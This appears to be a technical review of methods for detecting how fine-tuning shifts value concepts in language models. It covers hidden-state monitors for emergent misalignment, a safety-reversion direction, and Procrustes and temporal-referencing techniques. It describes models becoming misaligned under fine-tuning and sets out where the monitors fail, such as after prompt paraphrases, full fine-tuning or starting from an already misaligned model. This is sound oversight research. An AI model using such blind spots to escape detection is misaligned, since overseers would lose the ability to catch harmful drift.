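The most thorough test of fixed-direction projection concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, starts to give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Testing every checkpoint for emergent misalignment takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write answers and another model has to grade them. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tried to predict the test results from hidden states alone in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026).

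The researchers extracted seven directions from the starting model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each direction, they contrasted opposing instructions while keeping the questions the same. For harmlessness, five instructions told the model to be safe and five told it to disregard safety. They combined each instruction with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 hidden states on each side, and took the difference between the two means. They chose one layer per model, mainly by how strongly the directions could steer the model's answers.

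Every 10 training steps, Nghiem and colleagues ran 115 neutral prompts through the checkpoint, averaged the hidden states at the last token and projected the average onto the seven directions. The prompts covered technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics, and some pressed the model to agree, but none mentioned the traits. This gave seven changes since the start of training for each checkpoint. They divided these changes by the length of the starting model's mean hidden state, because typical lengths differed by a factor of about 80 between models.

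They used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mostly benign mixture with some harmful requests, and school mathematics. To measure behaviour, they asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned.

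The seven projections tended to change together. The first principal component, the direction along which the points vary most, explained 78.6% of the variance. Models moved along it toward being less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. But the projections would change together to some extent anyway, because the seven directions overlap. For example, one of the instructions on the low side of power-seeking tells the model to be fully corrigible. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the real changes in hidden states with random ones of equal size, the first component explained at most 54.5% of the variance in 95% of trials. After they corrected for the overlap, the real figure fell from 78.6% to 56.9%. The models did share a main direction of drift, but it accounts for less of the drift than the original figure suggests.

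For each model, the researchers then trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three datasets not used for calibration: number sequences, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

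Simpler measures did much worse with the same kind of predictor. A predictor that used only the position on the main axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. One that used the distance the mean hidden state had moved, in any direction, missed 24.0%. One that used seven directions for traits such as formality, humour and verbosity missed 36.9%, and one that used seven random directions missed 43.9%. The last two also used seven directions, so the choice of directions mattered, not just the number.

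Position on the main axis isn't enough to distinguish models that behave differently. Two LLaMA runs both ended about 0.49 along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. Their seven-number profiles did differ.

In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues checked whether the monitor responded to dangerous content or to fine-tuning in general. They took a dataset of answers that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each of the same prompts. They then trained every model separately on each version. The dangerous version led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the benign version to less than 0.5%. The benign runs still drifted 72% as far as the dangerous runs in LLaMA and 65% as far in Qwen. Without refitting, the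 monitor missed only 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worse on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints, but all the misses were close to the 6% threshold.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it flagged 16 at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test, four earlier and four later. Because it takes little compute, it is mainly useful for deciding which checkpoints need a full behavioural evaluation.

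The monitor also needs recalibration when the training setup changes. When calibrated on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints after the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead. Its predictions still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.93) but were too low. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, so the same displacement no longer corresponded to the same misalignment rate. A lower alarm threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but finding it required behavioural results from the new runs.

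Monitors did worse under some changes of setup. One calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Another, calibrated on clean starting models, never raised the alarm when fine-tuning began from a model that was already misaligned, and recalibration did not make it reliable. Fixed-direction projection measures distance from a starting point, so a model that starts out misaligned may have little further to move.

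The directions also depend on the exact instructions used to define them. When Nghiem and colleagues extracted the directions from random subsets of three instructions per side instead of five, the cosine with the full version averaged 0.94 but fell as low as 0.68, although the model had not changed. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the instructions, the monitor missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints at its usual threshold, up from 1.8%. A researcher who re-extracts directions should therefore use exactly the same prompts at each checkpoint.

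None of this shows what happened to a particular value concept. A monitor using only the honesty direction missed just 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, but the traits that mattered most differed almost completely from model to model. Nghiem and colleagues therefore advise reading the seven directions as a joint coordinate system rather than as separate measurements of seven traits. A fall in the honesty projection means that the model's typical hidden state has moved away from the states it had when told to be honest. Projecting neutral prompts onto a fixed harm direction cannot show whether the concept of harm has narrowed to physical injury, which was the overseer's question.

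### A direction taken from training history

A direction can also come from comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts, instead of two sets of prompts at one checkpoint. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, used such a direction to ask why harmless fine-tuning makes chat models less safe. They hypothesize that this fine-tuning moves a model partly back towards the more permissive state it was in before safety training.

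Nobody outside the developer can usually observe that earlier state. The researchers built stand-ins for it by briefly training the base model to follow instructions, without the safety training. If μ_H is a stand-in's mean hidden state on a fixed set of harmful prompts and μ_S is that of the released, safety-trained model, the reversion direction is

v = μ_H − μ_S

For Llama-3.1-8B, nine stand-ins built from three datasets gave directions with an average cosine of 0.863 between them, so the direction is not an artifact of one dataset.

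They then fine-tuned the released model on everyday instructions, school mathematics or structured data, and measured how much of its movement followed the reversion direction. With v̂ as the direction at length 1 and u_k as the change in the mean hidden state between successive checkpoints, their score is

A = (Σ_k u_k)·v̂ / Σ_k ‖u_k‖

The numerator is the net movement along the direction, and the denominator is the length of the whole path. A model that moves 3 units along the direction and 4 units at right angles to it, in one straight step, scores 3/5. Detours lengthen the path and lower the score.

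After a pilot with four runs, Poppi and Lukas fixed the direction and the test, then trained five more models. The reversion direction accounted for 29.5% of the new models' path. To estimate the chance level, the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the differences for individual prompts, which preserves their variability but removes the direction they share. In 95% of these trials, the figure was below 6.8%. The drift therefore had a predictable component, but most of the movement was in other directions.

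The stand-ins and the fine-tuned models may instead resemble each other because both had learned from ordinary, harmless instruction data. Poppi and Lukas acknowledge that their chance baseline does not rule this out. They also stress that the stand-ins approximate an earlier state and are not real ancestors of the released model. A developer that has kept its own checkpoints could use a real ancestor.

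Movement along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.958 with unsafe behaviour across 12 checkpoints from four runs, although checkpoints from the same run are not independent evidence. The researchers then intervened in training by penalising or rewarding movement along the reversion direction. After 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 24.6% of a set of test prompts, up from 2.8%. The figure was 5.7% when they penalised the movement and 48.8% when they rewarded it. The average results for the three conditions ranked in the same order in all six models they tried.

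Results with random directions weaken the case that this particular direction is responsible. In a separate set of runs, penalising movement along a random direction reduced unsafe answers for four of the five directions tried. The average reduction across all five was 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction in those runs. Some of the benefit seems to come from restraining the hidden states at all, and this may also be true of the penalty that Du and colleagues used to hold the refusal direction in place. The reversion direction differs in that the researchers could choose it in advance, whereas they had to test the random directions to learn which ones helped.

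The amount of movement is also a poor guide to harm. When Poppi and Lukas mixed examples of the model's own safe answers into its training, Llama's rate of unsafe answers on the safety test fell from 20.7% to 0.4%. But movement along the reversion direction shrank by only 31%, so a fixed-direction projection would still have shown more than two thirds of the usual drift.

### When the whole space turns

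Both measures also report drift when training rotates the whole representation space and the later layers rotate to match.

Suppose a starting checkpoint has a mean hidden state of (10, 0) on neutral prompts and a harm direction of (0, 1), so the mean's projection onto the harm direction is 0. Rotating the whole space by 30 degrees moves the mean to (8.66, 5) and the harm direction to (−0.5, 0.87). The cosine between the original and re-extracted harm directions is then 0.87, and the new mean's projection onto the original direction is 5. But the model doesn't represent the neutral prompts as any more harmful, because the new mean's projection onto the new direction is still 0. Rotation especially affects projection onto a fixed direction because the mean shared by all hidden states is often large, so even a small rotation can move part of it onto the harm direction.

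A useful check is to re-extract directions for unrelated concepts, such as formality or humour. If they have all turned about as much as the harm direction, a general change in the representations is more likely than a change in the concept of harm. Such a general change may explain the near-simultaneous changes that Maruyama and Pace saw in their seven harm directions.

The check can also fail in the opposite way, because a rotation in many dimensions doesn't have to turn every direction equally. It can turn one plane of a 4,000-dimensional space by 60 degrees and leave the other 3,998 dimensions alone. If the harm direction lies in that plane and the directions for formality and humour are orthogonal to it, the cosine between the old and new harm directions is 0.5, while the cosines for the other two concepts stay at 1. The model's behaviour hasn't changed if the later layers have turned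 the same plane, even though the harm concept alone appears to have changed.

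## Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

Comparing the harm direction with those for formality and humour is a crude way to find out whether training has turned the whole representation space. Orthogonal Procrustes estimates that turn from hundreds or thousands of vectors at once and undoes it before the comparison. (Procrustes was a robber in Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit a bed. The orthogonal version of the method only rotates and reflects.)

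### From anchors to an aligned cosine

The researcher starts with an anchor set of N words or prompts that should have the same meaning at both checkpoints. Their vectors at the earlier checkpoint form the columns of a matrix X, and their vectors at the later checkpoint form the columns of Y, in the same order. The researcher centres each matrix by subtracting its average column, then scales every column to length 1 so that a few very long vectors don't dominate the fit.

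Centring also discards any real movement of the average, so the distance between the two averages is worth recording separately. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses that distance to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model.

The next step is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

‖QX − Y‖²

which is the sum of the squared distances between each rotated anchor and its counterpart. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QXYᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms don't depend on Q, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a diagonal matrix between two orthogonal ones, here YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ. Substituting this gives

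tr(QXYᵀ) = tr(QVΣUᵀ) = tr(UᵀQVΣ) = Σᵢ zᵢᵢσᵢ

where the σᵢ are the singular values, none of them negative, and the zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = UᵀQV. Because Z is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives

Q = UVᵀ

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez et al., 2025) credits this solution to Schönemann (1966). It takes two lines of code, one for the decomposition and one for the product.

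Finally, the researcher subtracts the earlier anchors' average from the earlier vector for "harm" and multiplies the result by Q. They then subtract the later anchors' average from the later vector for "harm" and take the cosine between the two results. A concept direction needs no centring, so Q applies to it directly. Rotating the later checkpoint instead gives the same cosine, because the best map from later to earlier is Qᵀ.

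In a two-dimensional example, the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0, 1) and (−1, 0) at the later checkpoint. (The example leaves out centring, which would put two anchors on a single line.) A quarter turn maps both anchors perfectly. It also maps the vector for "harm" from (0.6, 0.8) to its later position, (−0.8, 0.6). The raw cosine between the two "harm" vectors is 0, but the aligned cosine is 1 because the rotation of the axes accounts for the whole change.

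If "harm" moves to (0, 1) instead, its raw cosine is 0.8 and its aligned cosine is 0.6. The raw cosine understates the change here because the anchors turned by 90 degrees and "harm" turned by only 37, so "harm" moved 53 degrees relative to the anchors.

### What Hamilton and colleagues used it for

Hamilton and colleagues trained 300-dimensional embeddings for each decade and fitted a map from each decade to the next. They defined a word's semantic displacement as one minus the cosine between its aligned vectors.

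To check whether this measure finds real changes, they took the ten words with the largest displacement in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. With skip-gram embeddings, they judged seven of the ten to be genuine shifts. One was "wanting", whose meaning changed from "lacking" to "wishing for". "Romance", also on the list, had moved only because some scanned book covers carried advertisements. With embeddings based on singular value decomposition of word counts, they judged four of the ten to be genuine.

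The paper's other test is less relevant to alignment. For 28 shifts known from dictionaries and earlier studies, it checks whether pairs of words moved closer together or further apart as expected, for example whether "gay" moved towards "homosexual". Skip-gram got every direction right on the largest English collection. But the test uses cosines between two words within the same decade, which no rotation can change, so the result supports the quality of the embeddings without showing that Procrustes works.

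Hamilton and colleagues then used displacement to propose two regularities. Frequent words change more slowly (the law of conformity), and words with many senses change faster than others of the same frequency (the law of innovation). In both cases the rate of change followed a power law, with exponents between −1.24 and −0.30 for frequency and between 0.08 and 0.53 for the number of senses, depending on the language and collection. These results used skip-gram embeddings, with training for each decade starting from the previous decade's vectors, so the embeddings shared a lineage, as fine-tuned checkpoints do.

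Nobody appears to have tested whether the same regularities hold across checkpoints. If they did, a rare term such as "non-maleficence" would look less stable than "harm" for reasons unrelated to the model's values. A fair comparison would match each term with neutral words of similar frequency and the same number of senses.

### Changed words in the fit

Hamilton and colleagues fitted their maps to the whole vocabulary, including the words that had changed. Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* that this objective contradicts itself. The fit minimizes the distance between each word's mapped vector and its later vector, but the goal is to find words for which that distance should be large.

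In the example, when "harm" moves to (0, 1) and the researcher includes it in the fit alongside the two anchors, the best map rotates 17.1 degrees away from the quarter turn, towards the new position of "harm". The aligned cosine of "harm" rises from 0.6 to 0.81, while those of the anchors fall from 1 to 0.96. The fit therefore understates the change in "harm" and makes the two anchors appear to have changed when they didn't.

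The strength of this effect depends on the number of anchors per dimension. If N anchors are spread evenly over d dimensions and "harm" has turned by an angle θ relative to them, including it swings the map by an angle φ, where

tan φ = sin θ / (2N/d + cos θ)

With 10,000 words in 300 dimensions, φ is 0.7 degrees and the cosine of "harm" rises only from 0.60 to 0.61. With 5,000 prompts and 4,000-dimensional hidden states, φ is 14.5 degrees and the cosine rises to 0.78. Alignment therefore inflates the cosine of a single changed word only slightly in most historical work, but could inflate it substantially with checkpoints.

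Leaving "harm" out of the fit solves the problem for "harm" but not for other anchors that have changed without the researcher's knowledge. These anchors distort the fit more if they have moved in similar ways. *Unsupervised detection of diachronic word sense evolution* (2018) questions two assumptions behind alignment: that a linear map can turn one space into the other, and that most words keep their meaning.

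Gonen and colleagues also object that names are hard to map from one space to another and crowd the top of the list of changed words unless they are filtered out. They add that the list changes when the embeddings are retrained on the same texts with a different random seed. This second problem matters less for checkpoints, because a saved model gives the same hidden states for a prompt every time, but a different choice of anchor prompts could still change the result. Gonen and colleagues propose dropping alignment and comparing a word's nearest neighbours instead.

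### Choosing better anchors

Others have kept the method and tried to improve the anchors. The simplest approach is to use words expected to be stable, such as very frequent words, based on the law of conformity.

Another approach is to fit the map, discard the words that fit badly, and fit it again. In *DUKweb*, Tsakalidis, Basile and colleagues (2021) tried this on embeddings of British web pages from 2000 to 2013. They ranked 47,834 words by how much each had changed since 2000 and looked for 65 words that had gained a new meaning according to the Oxford English Dictionary, which a perfect ranking would put at the top. Overall, the extra fits made little difference. When the fit used all words, the 65 were on average 28.7% of the way down the list. The average was 28.9% after a second fit on the most stable words, and 27.4% after a fit on words that had been stable over the whole period.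 But that last fit also reduced the share of the 65 words in the top tenth from 29.6% to 27.3%.

Gruppi, Adalı and Chen (2021), in *Fake it Till You Make it*, train a classifier to choose the anchors. There are no labelled examples of changed words to train it on, so they make some. They take a word's vector v in one of the two spaces and push it towards the vector t of another word:

v ← v + rt

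In one experiment, the researchers set r to 0.25. The artificial change imitates a word that has started to appear in the other word's contexts. The classifier takes a word's vectors from both spaces as input and learns to tell these artificial changes from current anchors. It then labels the whole vocabulary. The words it labels stable become the new anchors, and the researchers refit the map and repeat the cycle.

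Their illustration uses English texts from 1810 to 1860 and from the later twentieth century onwards. "Bit" gained its computing sense between these periods, while "bag" kept its meaning. When every word served as an anchor, the cosine distances were 0.40 for "bit" and 0.41 for "bag", so the two words seemed to have changed about equally. With the learned anchors, the distances were 0.61 for "bit" and 0.01 for "bag".

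The average benefit was much smaller than this example suggests. The table gives the share of test words from a 2020 competition on semantic change that were correctly classified as changed or unchanged with each choice of anchors.

| Anchors | English | German | Latin | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared words | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Learned by the classifier | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
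| Most frequent 10% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Least frequent 10% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The test lists had only a few dozen words per language, so the classifier's gain over using all shared words amounts to about one word in each. In Latin and Swedish, the rarest words made the best anchors, the opposite of what the law of conformity suggests. No rule for choosing anchors has consistently worked best, so a result that depends on one set of anchors deserves little confidence.

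Methods that pick anchors by how well they fit can also mislabel a large group of words as stable when the words have moved together, because a map that follows the group will fit it well.

### Anchors for checkpoints

In a language model, the anchors can be hidden states instead of word embeddings. The researcher gives both checkpoints the same few thousand texts, such as recipes, weather reports and descriptions of machinery, and takes each checkpoint's hidden state at the same layer and token position. The texts should have nothing to do with harm, honesty or refusal.

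Orthogonal Procrustes alignment requires more anchors than dimensions, because N centred anchors span at most N − 1 dimensions. The fit does not determine the map on the remaining dimensions, so the software fills in that part arbitrarily. Suppose the two checkpoints are identical and half of the squared length of the "harm" vector lies outside the anchors' span. If the software fills in the rest of the map at random, the aligned cosine will be about 0.5 instead of 1.

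Even recent studies can have too few anchors. In *Dynamics of Meaning*, Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026) traced Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, from the thirteenth century to the twentieth. They found 210 words that occurred in all six centuries they compared, and dropped the sixteenth century because including it would have left only 80. The 210 anchors are enough for their 50-dimensional embeddings, but they used the same words for a second set of embeddings, built on a pre-trained model with 300 dimensions, which leaves about 90 dimensions unconstrained. Hidden states need more anchors because they have thousands of dimensions, but prompts are much easier to obtain than historical Sinhala texts.

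*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) works at the necessary scale, using 26,074 text sequences as anchors to map the hidden states of smaller Pythia models onto those of the largest one in a space of 5,120 dimensions. But it compares models of different sizes rather than successive rounds of training.

The closest published precedent for a study of value concepts is *Double Trouble*, by Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026). They trained 40 small language models, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages, to test whether the second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They fitted a Procrustes map between pairs of models on 3,000 common English words and tested it on 1,000 other concepts, including family, religion, law and moral norms. They fitted a separate map at each of the 12 layers and repeated the comparison on checkpoints saved every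 500 training steps. As a baseline, they compared English-only models that differed only in random seed.

Much of this design would suit a study of checkpoints, especially separating anchors from test concepts and fitting each layer separately. But the study's main result doesn't depend on the alignment. Its score is the difference between two models in where a concept lies between two opposites, such as individualism and collectivism. Each position is a dot product between vectors from the same model, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Any rotation would therefore have given the same average difference, 0.386. Mukherjee and colleagues report this value both when they fitted the map to token embeddings and when they fitted it to hidden states, and they present the agreement as a sign that the finding is robust.

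No published study appears to have fitted a Procrustes map on neutral prompts and used it to track a value concept across a chat model's checkpoints.

### Chains and single references

Hamilton and colleagues mapped each decade to the next. Doing the same for 20 rounds of training would mean multiplying 20 maps to get from the first checkpoint to the last, and each map has its own fitting error. If each map misplaces "harm" by 5 degrees, the total error is about 22 degrees when the errors are in unrelated directions and 100 degrees when they are all in the same direction. A map fitted directly between the first and last checkpoints has only one such error, although it may be larger because more anchors will have changed over the longer interval.

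Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can also hide slow drift. If a concept vector turns 3 degrees per round, always in the same direction, its cosine with the previous round's vector stays above 0.998. After 20 rounds it has turned 60 degrees, and its cosine with the original vector is 0.5.

Mapping every checkpoint to one fixed reference avoids both problems. Tsakalidis and colleagues measured every year against 2000, and Jayatilleke and de Silva measured every century against the thirteenth. Maystre and colleagues did the same with a film recommendation system that they retrained each month on recent ratings. Mapping each new version to the first let software built for the first version use the later ones.

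The choice of reference can affect the results, as *Room to Glo* (Shoemark, 2019) found for word embeddings. For the overseer, the natural reference is the checkpoint just before the training under examination. A checkpoint from the start of pre-training would be a poor reference because its "harm" vector reflects little more than random weights. Tsakalidis and colleagues also mention generalised Procrustes, which fits all the spaces at once to an average space. This avoids favouring one checkpoint, but the average includes the late checkpoints whose drift the overseer wants to detect.

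### What alignment can erase

Alignment undoes any rotation that the anchors share, whether or not the later layers have changed to match. This holds even when the rotation affects only one plane out of thousands, as long as the anchors vary within that plane. Procrustes can therefore detect a rotation that a comparison with formality and humour would miss, but alignment removes that rotation as if it were harmless.

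*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) deliberately uses Procrustes in this way. It aligns the layers of a single model to study how the model performs logical deductions, and compares rotation to turning a Rubik's cube in one's hands for a better view rather than twisting its faces. The comparison depends on stated assumptions, including that facts remain facts from layer to layer. An overseer comparing checkpoints can't make the equivalent assumption that the concept of harm has stayed the same, because that is what the overseer is trying to find out.

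Alignment can also erase a change that didn't affect neutral text, if the anchor set includes value-laden prompts. For example, training might turn the vectors for harm, cruelty and danger by 60 degrees within one plane and leave neutral prompts where they were. If the value-laden anchors have three times as much squared length in that plane as the neutral ones, the best map turns the plane by 46 degrees. "Harm" then appears to move only 14 degrees, and its aligned cosine is 0.97 when it should be 0.5. The error would be hard to see in the neutral anchors, because most of their length lies in other dimensions. This is Gonen and colleagues' objection again, applied to a family of concepts, so removing only the word "harm" from the fit would not solve the problem.

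For checkpoints of shared lineage, researchers should therefore report the raw cosine and the aligned cosine together.

| Raw cosine | Aligned cosine | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The concept and the anchors have both stayed roughly in place |
| Low | High | The concept and the anchors have turned together |
| Low | Low | The concept has moved relative to the anchors |
| High | Low | The anchors have turned and the concept has not, or the fit is poor |

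The distance ‖Q − I‖ measures the size of the fitted rotation. It is 0 if the rotation changes nothing and about √(2d) for a random rotation, which is about 89 in 4,000 dimensions. A large value between a model and its own fine-tuned version would be surprising, and the first explanation to rule out would be that the fit used too few anchors.

When the raw cosine is low and the aligned one is high, an experiment like Laubrock's could show which is right. The researcher would feed hidden states from the later checkpoint's lower layers into the earlier checkpoint's upper layers, once unchanged and once after mapping them back with Procrustes. If the mapped states reproduce the later model's answers better, its upper layers have probably rotated along with its hidden states, and only the axes have changed. If the unchanged states do better, the later model's upper layers still use the old coordinates,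 and alignment has erased a real change. Nobody appears to have used the experiment this way.

### Looser maps

Some researchers drop the requirement that the map be orthogonal and allow any linear map W. The best one is

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

An unrestricted linear map can stretch, squeeze and shear the space as well as rotate it, so it always fits the anchors at least as well as the orthogonal map Q does. In the two-dimensional example with "harm" included in the fit, the squared error falls from 0.56 to 0.40. The cosines of the two anchors rise from 0.96 to 0.98 and 0.97, but the cosine of "harm" also rises, from 0.81 to 0.89, which is further from its true value of 0.6.

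A linear map can also undo changes that a rotation can't, such as compression that makes the representations of cruelty and bluntness almost indistinguishable. When there are no more anchors than dimensions, a linear map can usually fit the anchors perfectly, however much their representations have changed.

A smaller error does not prove that an alignment is better. Jayatilleke and de Silva compared the strict Procrustes solution with a map fitted with only a small penalty for departing from orthogonality. For their 50-dimensional embeddings, the looser map reduced the average mismatch from 174 to 157. The strict solution is already the best of all orthogonal maps, so the looser map must have reduced the mismatch by distorting the space.

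Maystre and colleagues tested whether such distortion matters in practice by using the aligned embeddings to find similar films and predict a film's genre. Strict Procrustes beat the unrestricted linear map on both tasks. They say it did better at finding similar films because a rotation preserves the relations between films. They describe a similar development in earlier work on translation, from unrestricted maps between languages to ones that preserve each language's geometry.

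Maps less constrained than a rotation can also exaggerate change in concepts that weren't used to fit them. When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the rotation with an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), the average error on the anchor words fell from 0.041 to 0.030, but the difference between models on the held-out concepts rose from 0.386 to 0.580. A rotation can't affect that score, so the entire increase comes from the affine map distorting one of the two spaces.

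## Methods that need no alignment: temporal referencing and neighbour overlap

The accuracy of a fitted map depends on its anchors, and the map can erase the change that the overseer wants to find. Two methods from research on semantic change need no map. Temporal referencing trains a single embedding on the texts of all periods, so all the vectors share one coordinate system. Neighbour overlap keeps the spaces separate and compares lists of each word's nearest neighbours instead of vectors.

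### One embedding for all periods

Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Out*, applied temporal referencing to American texts from 1920 to 1970. They replaced each occurrence of a chosen target word with a token tagged with the decade, so "computer" became computer_1920 or computer_1930. They then trained one embedding on all the decades together, in which every tagged token has its own vector. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between computer_1920 and computer_1930 measures how much the word's use changed.

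Skip-gram learns from pairs of a word and a context word, here at most five positions away. A target word carries its tag only when it is the first word in the pair, not when it is the context word. Suppose a text from the 1960s contains "the computer printed a report", and both "computer" and "report" are target words. The training pairs then include (computer_1960, report) and (report_1960, computer), but never (computer_1960, report_1960).

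The untagged context words hold the periods together. Skip-gram predicts a word's contexts from dot products, so if "computer" keeps the same contexts for two decades, its two tagged vectors u and v need the same dot product with every context vector c:

u·c = v·c, so (u − v)·c = 0 for every c

With thousands of context words and only 300 dimensions, the context vectors normally span the whole space, so u − v must be zero. If the researchers had tagged the context words too, the decades would share no vectors, and each decade's space would again have its own arbitrary orientation.

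The method therefore assumes that context words keep roughly the same meaning throughout. If "printed" changes meaning, it still gets only one context vector, which blends its old and new uses.

### Tests on shuffled texts and planted changes

To estimate how much of the measured change was noise, Dubossarsky and colleagues trained each model on the real decades and again on texts shuffled across decades. Shuffling spreads any real change evenly, so any distance between the shuffled "decades" is noise. They subtracted this noise from the average distance in the real texts. For skip-gram embeddings, the difference was 0.033 with Procrustes alignment and 0.059 with temporal referencing.

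For count vectors, temporal referencing raised the difference only from 0.028 to 0.033. Each coordinate of a count vector records how strongly a word is associated with one context word, so vectors from different decades can be compared without alignment. Temporal referencing can therefore help them only by pooling the context words' statistics over more text. The researchers attribute the larger gain for skip-gram partly to removing alignment noise. This is plausible, but pooling might also help a trained embedding more than it helps count vectors.

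A method with little noise could still miss real changes, so the researchers added artificial ones to the texts, a procedure they call sense injection. They divided recent American texts at random into seven artificial periods, so no word should change between periods by itself. They then paired a recipient word with a donor word. The recipient occurs only in its own contexts in the first periods. Over four steps, they added the donor's contexts a quarter at a time, replacing the donor with the recipient, until the recipient had equal amounts of both. For example, if "horde" is the donor and "shoulders" the recipient, "a horde of invaders" becomes "a shoulders of invaders" in the later texts.

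The researchers used 356 word pairs, 196 with related meanings (such as "maker" and "creator") and 160 with unrelated ones. Injection also doubles the recipient's frequency, which can itself move its vector, so they made 356 control words more frequent in the same way, but using the words' own contexts so that they gained no new meaning.

Seven periods give six distances between neighbouring periods. The researchers classified a word as changed if its largest distance fell on one of the four injection steps, and as stable if it fell on the first or last step. Picking a step at random would correctly classify 67% of the changed words and 33% of the stable ones. The table gives the share that each method classified correctly.

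| Words | Count vectors, separate periods | Count vectors, temporal referencing | Skip-gram, Procrustes alignment | Skip-gram, temporal referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable controls | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Changed, unrelated donor | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Changed, related donor | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The advantage of temporal referencing over alignment comes mostly from the stable control words, on which aligned skip-gram did little better than chance. As a control word becomes more frequent, its vector becomes more accurate, so the distance between neighbouring periods should be largest at the start and then shrink. With temporal referencing, the average distance clearly followed this pattern. With aligned skip-gram, alignment noise made the decline flatter and more erratic, so the largest distance often fell in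 the middle and led to a false detection of change.

For the changed words, the average distance peaked at the first injection and then declined, partly because each injection changed the mixture less than the one before. The donor's contexts make up 20% of the recipient's uses after the first injection, then 33%, 43% and 50%. A comparison of successive checkpoints could likewise detect the start of a gradual drift and miss the rest.

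Temporal referencing's lead over alignment was less clear on other measures. In a comparison of 13 words that really changed between 1920 and 1970 with 19 that didn't, the changed words had an average distance 50% higher than the stable ones with temporal referencing and 38% higher with alignment. For the injected words, the figures were 26% and 24%.

The tagged vectors also have informative neighbours. "Tape" was close to "ribbon" and "adhesive" up to the 1940s and to "recorder" and "stereo" from the 1950s. Neighbours are less reliable for rare words. The vectors nearest to computer_1920 included aeroplane_1970 and racism_1930, probably because these words were also rare in their tagged decades. Dubossarsky and colleagues note that even the words closest to the early "computer" vectors were not very close.

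There is also evidence against temporal referencing. *A Wind of Change* (Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues, 2019) tested a close relative called word injection, which replaces the target word with a placeholder in one of two corpora before mixing them. The test used two lists of 22 German words. People had rated how much each word's use differed between the late eighteenth and late nineteenth centuries for one list, and between general and cookery texts for the other. Procrustes alignment consistently agreed with these ratings better than word injection did. With its best settings, Procrustes alignment had a correlation with the ratings of 0.87 on the historical list and 0.85 on the cookery list.

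The German lists test whether a method correctly ranks words by how much they differ, while the planted changes test whether it distinguishes changed words from unchanged ones. An overseer with a few value terms mainly needs to know whether a term has changed at all, which favours temporal referencing. But neither result comes from text that a language model wrote.

Schlechtweg and colleagues also tested the older way of avoiding alignment, in which training on the later texts starts from the earlier vectors. Its average correlation with the human ratings was −0.02 on the historical list and 0.08 on the cookery list. They suspect that the method mostly measures frequency, because training updates a word's vector more often if the word is common in the later texts. Fine-tuning also starts from earlier weights, so a value term that is common in the fine-tuning data might move further than a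 rare one.

### Tagging the rounds of training

To use temporal referencing on checkpoints, the overseer gives every checkpoint the same prompts and samples several answers to each with the same settings. The overseer tags the value terms in the answers by round (e.g. "harm_r1", "harm_r2") and trains one embedding on all the answers. The cosine between harm_r1 and harm_r5 shows how similarly the checkpoints from rounds 1 and 5 use the word, and the neighbours of each tagged vector show what the word has moved towards.

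This method measures how the checkpoints use "harm" in their outputs, not how their hidden states represent it. A model may start writing "unsafe" where it used to write "harmful" without representing the idea differently, and another model's hidden states may change without affecting its answers to these prompts. But the method needs only text, so it also works for models whose weights are secret and models with no shared lineage.

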